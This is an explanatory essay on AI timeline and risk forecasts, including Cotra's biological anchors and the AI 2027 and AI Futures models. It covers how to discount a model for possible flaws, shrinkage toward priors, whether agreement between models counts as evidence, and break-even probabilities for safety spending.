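In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky agrees with most of the criticisms of Cotra's report but still relies on it. Climate scientists include every major factor they can identify when they estimate a future temperature, whereas Cotra's model leaves out obstacles other than computing power. It also assumes that companies will train AI by brute trial and error, which Karnofsky considers unlikely. He therefore uses the model to work out which probabilities a reasonable person could defend, rather than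 to find the most likely year.

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's estimate | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% |

Cotra's figures imply that by 2060 companies could afford training runs almost as large as anyone thinks necessary. They would also have had 40 years to solve other problems, such as finding the right training data. Someone who puts the probability of transformative AI by then below 25% has to explain what would still be stopping companies from building it.

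The lower ends of these ranges have held up better than the upper end for 2036. Karnofsky had little sympathy for estimates above 50% for that year, and many forecasters now give estimates that high. The model was always better suited to setting a latest date for AI's arrival than an earliest one. A commenter quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains that if evolution's design for the brain was inefficient, researchers could match it with less computing power than the model assumes. The latest date can also be wrong. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec used the growth of computing power to predict human-level AI by 2010. Computers reached his projected power two years early, but human-level AI did not follow, partly because he had not counted the computation needed for training.

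In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander recommends treating forecasts "lightly, as small updates" that reduce near-total uncertainty to partial uncertainty. He objects to what he calls the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy, which is concluding that nothing unusual will happen because a forecast could be wrong. When he first reviewed Cotra's report in 2022, it barely changed his mind, because her date fell between two forecasts he already trusted. He also doubted that a different date would change many decisions, because funders had so few promising projects that they would have paid for both five-year and 30-year research programmes.

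### The case for leaving models out of decisions

titotal thinks a model needs either a strong conceptual justification or a successful test against existing data before anyone acts on it, and that the AI 2027 timelines model had neither. Adding detail doesn't solve the problem. Even a simplified version of its main curve has six parameters, fitted to 11 data points, and it still omits the supply of data, regulation and the number of talented researchers. titotal advises people to choose plans that work under extreme uncertainty and to avoid actions that would badly hurt them if the forecast is wrong.

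Several readers replied that following this advice requires at least rough odds. One, who works on AI governance, pointed out that the best plans for short and long timelines can conflict. Someone who expects AGI within a few years might go into state politics now, while someone who expects it in 30 years might build up expertise in a federal agency. Doing nothing also relies on a guess about timelines. This reader thought that most people who had acted on AI 2027 had made reasonable hedges, such as saving less or delaying having children. But delaying children is harder to reverse than the word "hedge" suggests, so titotal's warning applies to some of these choices.

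Another commenter argued that a flawed model can be worse than none. They thought people would have been better off without the economist Paul Samuelson's model, which forecast that Soviet output would overtake America's. Their opponent replied that intuition is also a kind of model and deserves no special trust. Both points can be right. A formal model does harm when its equations and graphs lead people to trust it more than its underlying guesses justify. One reader feared that AI 2027 would be used this way to justify a more hostile policy towards China, making war more likely.

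In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object only to using probabilities of catastrophe in public policy. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification. Insurers can base estimates of accident risk on records of similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids using physics and the frequency of small impacts. Nobody has comparable records or theory for AI, so forecasters are guessing. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, even after months of debate.

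A good track record can't show whose guess to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that if the two answered different questions, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably, on a standard scoring rule, that the other forecaster is better. If they answered the same questions, it would take roughly 100,000, which is still far more than anyone will answer.

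In a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary either. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, defends using probabilities of rare events in policy, though she works for the forecasting site Metaculus and so has an interest in the answer. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the Challenger space shuttle, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to support their warnings. It argues that people have to work with rough probabilities when doing nothing is one of the options.

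These replies show that governments can't avoid judging the risk, but not that a published percentage improves that judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument works well against a minister who cites one estimate to justify a costly law, but much less well against a policy that makes sense whether the risk is 0.25% or 12%.

### Discounting for a possible flaw

A user who neither accepts nor ignores a model needs some way to discount it. The formula from Ord and colleagues does this by combining the model's output with what the user would believe if the model turned out to be unsound. Suppose a model gives an 80% chance of an Automated Coder by 2030. The user thinks it equally likely to be sound or unsound, and would put the chance at 30% if it were unsound. The discounted probability is

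(0.8 × 0.5) + (0.3 × 0.5) = 0.55, or 55%.

The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy amounts to replacing the 30% fallback with zero. Even then the answer is 40%, which is hardly reassuring. With the 30% fallback, changing either that figure or the user's trust in the model by ten percentage points changes the answer by five points.

To estimate the chance that a model is sound, Ord and colleagues split it into three parts:

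P(sound) = P(theory is adequate) × P(model is adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations are correct).

In the AI 2027 timelines model, the theory would include the idea that longer time horizons lead to automated research. The superexponential curve is part of the model, and the speed-up bug was a calculation error. If the theory has an 80% chance of being right, the model 70% and the calculation 90%, these multiply to only about a 50% chance that all three are right. Similarly, if each of the 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model has an independent 2% chance of being wrong enough to ruin the forecast, the chance that none of them ruins it is only 51%.

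For the tiny risks that Ord and colleagues studied, such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth, doubt about the argument almost always raises the estimate. With models of AI risk, doubt can raise or lower it. If a model has a 50% chance of being sound, and we would otherwise estimate the risk at 30%, then an 80% estimate falls to 55% and a 5% estimate rises to 17.5%.

Narayanan and Kapoor note that no model can estimate the probability that it is wrong, so anyone who corrects for that probability ends up with a partly subjective number. Ord and colleagues accept that accurate values are usually unobtainable. The formula is still useful because people who use it have to state the estimate they would fall back on if the model were wrong, which they otherwise tend to leave out.

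### Shrinking an estimate toward a prior

Karnofsky proposed a different discount in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), written when he ran the charity evaluator GiveWell. It starts with restaurant reviews. Most people would choose a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging five, because three reviews are weak evidence that a restaurant is far better than average. The same reasoning applies to any rough estimate. The user starts with a prior, a view formed without the estimate, and adjusts it more when the estimate is more reliable.

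Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, worked out the mathematics for GiveWell. If the prior and the estimate's error both follow bell curves, then

adjusted value = (prior ÷ V₁ + estimate ÷ V₂) ÷ (1 ÷ V₁ + 1 ÷ V₂),

where V₁ is the variance of the prior and V₂ the variance of the estimate's error. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, which is roughly the size of a typical error. For example, suppose someone's prior date for an AI milestone is 2045, with a standard deviation of ten years, and a model gives 2029.

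| Standard deviation of the model's error | Adjusted date |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 2032 |
| 10 years | 2037 |
| 20 years | 2042 |

The spread of a simulation's results is a poor guide to its error, because it reflects only the inputs the modeller varied. Past revisions are a better guide. In April 2026, for example, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their medians by a year and a half.

The prior is at least as hard to choose. GiveWell describes a beer-rating site that treats each beer as if it had ten extra reviews with an average rating, with no formal reason for choosing ten. When the site apparently lowered that number, its rankings changed dramatically. People who disagree about AI often have different priors, and the base rates for comparable projects are consistent with a wide range of them.

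Shrinkage is especially severe for extreme claims. If the prior has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and an estimate of X has an error as large as X, the adjusted value is X ÷ (X² + 1). An estimate of 10 shrinks to about 0.1, and one of 100 shrinks to 0.01. GiveWell uses this to dismiss people who promise astronomical benefits on almost no evidence. The result depends on the prior being a bell curve, which makes values far from the average practically impossible. Someone in 1700 who used such a prior for economic growth would have dismissed the possibility of the Industrial Revolution. *Big Bang, Low Bar* adds that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny, so claims about AI risk don't resemble those promises.

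Shrinkage works best when a model's inputs are noisy but its structure is sound. When the structure is in doubt, Ord and colleagues' method is better. In the example, shrinkage with equal errors gives 2037. A planner who thinks the model is either roughly right or worthless should instead prepare for both 2029 and 2045, because 2037 may be unlikely in either case.

Two estimates can be equal after discounting even though one rests on much better evidence. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* argues that people should still hesitate more before acting on the less certain reasoning. This makes sense when waiting would bring better evidence with little downside, but less sense when the chance to act will soon be gone.

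### How modellers discount their own results

The people who build these models rarely adopt their output unchanged. In 2025, Eli Lifland's median was 2030, later than the December 2028 date from his model. He again chose a later date than the model's in the August 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, but he added less time because the team had tested the new model more thoroughly. He also thought the new model might understate how much a shortage of training data could slow progress.

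Brendan Halstead explicitly discounted the model's forecasts, lowering the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. Under Ord and colleagues' formula, he could get those numbers by giving the model an 80% chance of being sound and using probabilities of 20% and 40% if it isn't. He could also get them by giving it a 50% chance and using 50% and 70%, so the discounted numbers alone don't show how much he trusts the model.

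Lifland and Halstead both treated unknown problems as a reason for later dates. Forecasters may well overlook obstacles more often than shortcuts, but their errors have gone both ways. Moravec's date and the one in AI 2027 were too early, while Cotra's now looks too late. Widening a forecast in both directions is therefore usually safer than only moving it later. Halstead was more balanced about takeoff. He capped its length in most simulations, because the model omits AI's help with making chips, and set a minimum of six months in a quarter of them to allow for delays the model might also omit.

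### When agreement between models is evidence

Kokotajlo barely changed his model's date and became slightly more confident in it, because the methods based on time horizon, uplift and revenue had, in his words, "independently" agreed. The AI Futures Project called the agreement a somewhat encouraging sign.

All three methods estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, then use the same simulation to forecast when a company will have that much. The revenue method relies on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the simulation also calculates from effective compute. If the requirement is two years away and effective compute grows a third more slowly, all three dates move back by a year. Halstead noted that the growth data were rough and that nobody had updated them since December.

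The inputs were not fully independent either. The team had acknowledged that unconscious bias was possible, and Lifland had seen the output of a simple uplift model before he set his inputs for that method. Kokotajlo chose his doubling time for uplift partly by deferring to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, so agreement between forecasters is also weaker evidence.

Suppose each of three methods has a 50% chance of a serious flaw. If the flaws are independent, the chance that all three methods are flawed is only 12.5%. But if the methods share a part that has a 40% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are flawed is at least 40%, so the second and third methods add very little to the first.

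Ord and colleagues give a better example of independent support, from the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider. Physicists first argued that any black holes it made would quickly evaporate. If they didn't evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge, and the Earth would already have survived similar ones produced by cosmic rays. If they were stable and uncharged, the survival of very dense stars showed that they would grow too slowly to matter. Each argument was meant to hold even if the previous one failed.

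Agreement between forecasts has already misled AI forecasters. Alexander originally counted it in Cotra's favour that her date was close to those from expert surveys and forecasting sites. Yudkowsky replied with Platt's Law, a half-serious rule that every forecast puts human-level AI about 30 years away. Astral Codex Ten reports that the researcher Matthew Barnett checked past predictions, excluding any for after 2100, and found that the median was 25 years away. Cotra's median was about 32 years away. Most of the forecasts from around 2020 now look too late, so their agreement may have reflected a shared habit.

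titotal's six curves illustrate the same problem. Most of them reach a superhuman coder within ten years, but only because most assume that current trends will continue and that METR's time horizon is a good measure of progress. A useful question to ask about two models that agree is what discovery would ruin one and leave the other intact. If METR's tasks turned out to be unrepresentative, the uplift method would survive. If effective compute grew more slowly than expected, it would fail along with the others.

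### What different decisions need

How accurate a model must be depends on the decision. Some decisions require only a direction, such as whether AI deserves more attention than it gets, while others require an order of magnitude or a date.

| The decision needs | Example | Are current models good enough? |
|---|---|---|
| A direction | Whether to put more money into AI safety | Yes, if the answer is the same across the plausible range |
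| An order of magnitude | Whether a policy would delay AI by months or years | Sometimes, though less often for the risk of catastrophe |
| A date | Whether a research programme should last two years or ten | Rarely |

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky calls Cotra's method the biggest influence on his timelines apart from his trust in other people. He wanted only a rough indication of how seriously to take the possibility that AI would transform the world this century. A 10% chance by 2036 and a 40% chance both justify taking it seriously, so Cotra's model served his purpose even though its median now looks wrong.

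For spending decisions, it helps to calculate the probability at which a policy breaks even. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by one hundredth. Counting the loss at $100 trillion, roughly one year of the world's output, the measure pays for itself if

probability of catastrophe > $1 billion ÷ (0.01 × $100 trillion) = 0.1%.

The measure is worthwhile at both Carlsmith's 5% and the tournament superforecasters' median of 0.38%, so the choice doesn't require settling which is right, although the two estimates refer to different kinds of catastrophe. If the measure cost $20 billion, the break-even probability would be 2%, which lies between the two estimates, and the choice would depend on a disagreement that nobody has been able to resolve. The one-hundredth is also a guess, and it affects the result as much as the probability does.

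Decisions that depend on a date are the hardest to base on these models, since the AI Futures Project's medians have moved by a year or more several times since April 2025. A planner can sometimes replace the date with a trigger, a measurement that will prompt a specific action. One commenter on Cotra's report did something similar in 2015, when his employer asked him to forecast the 2025 market for carbon fibre in cars. Reasonable assumptions gave answers that differed more than a thousandfold, so instead of publishing a number he drew a flowchart of how the market might develop and how companies should respond to each event.

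A trigger has to leave enough time to act. If a government needs a year to bring in a rule and the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the horizon will grow about tenfold before the rule takes effect, so the government should set the trigger at about a tenth of the level that worries it. Someone also has to keep measuring the horizon, and Kokotajlo has warned that tasks long enough to test the best models may soon cost too much to build.
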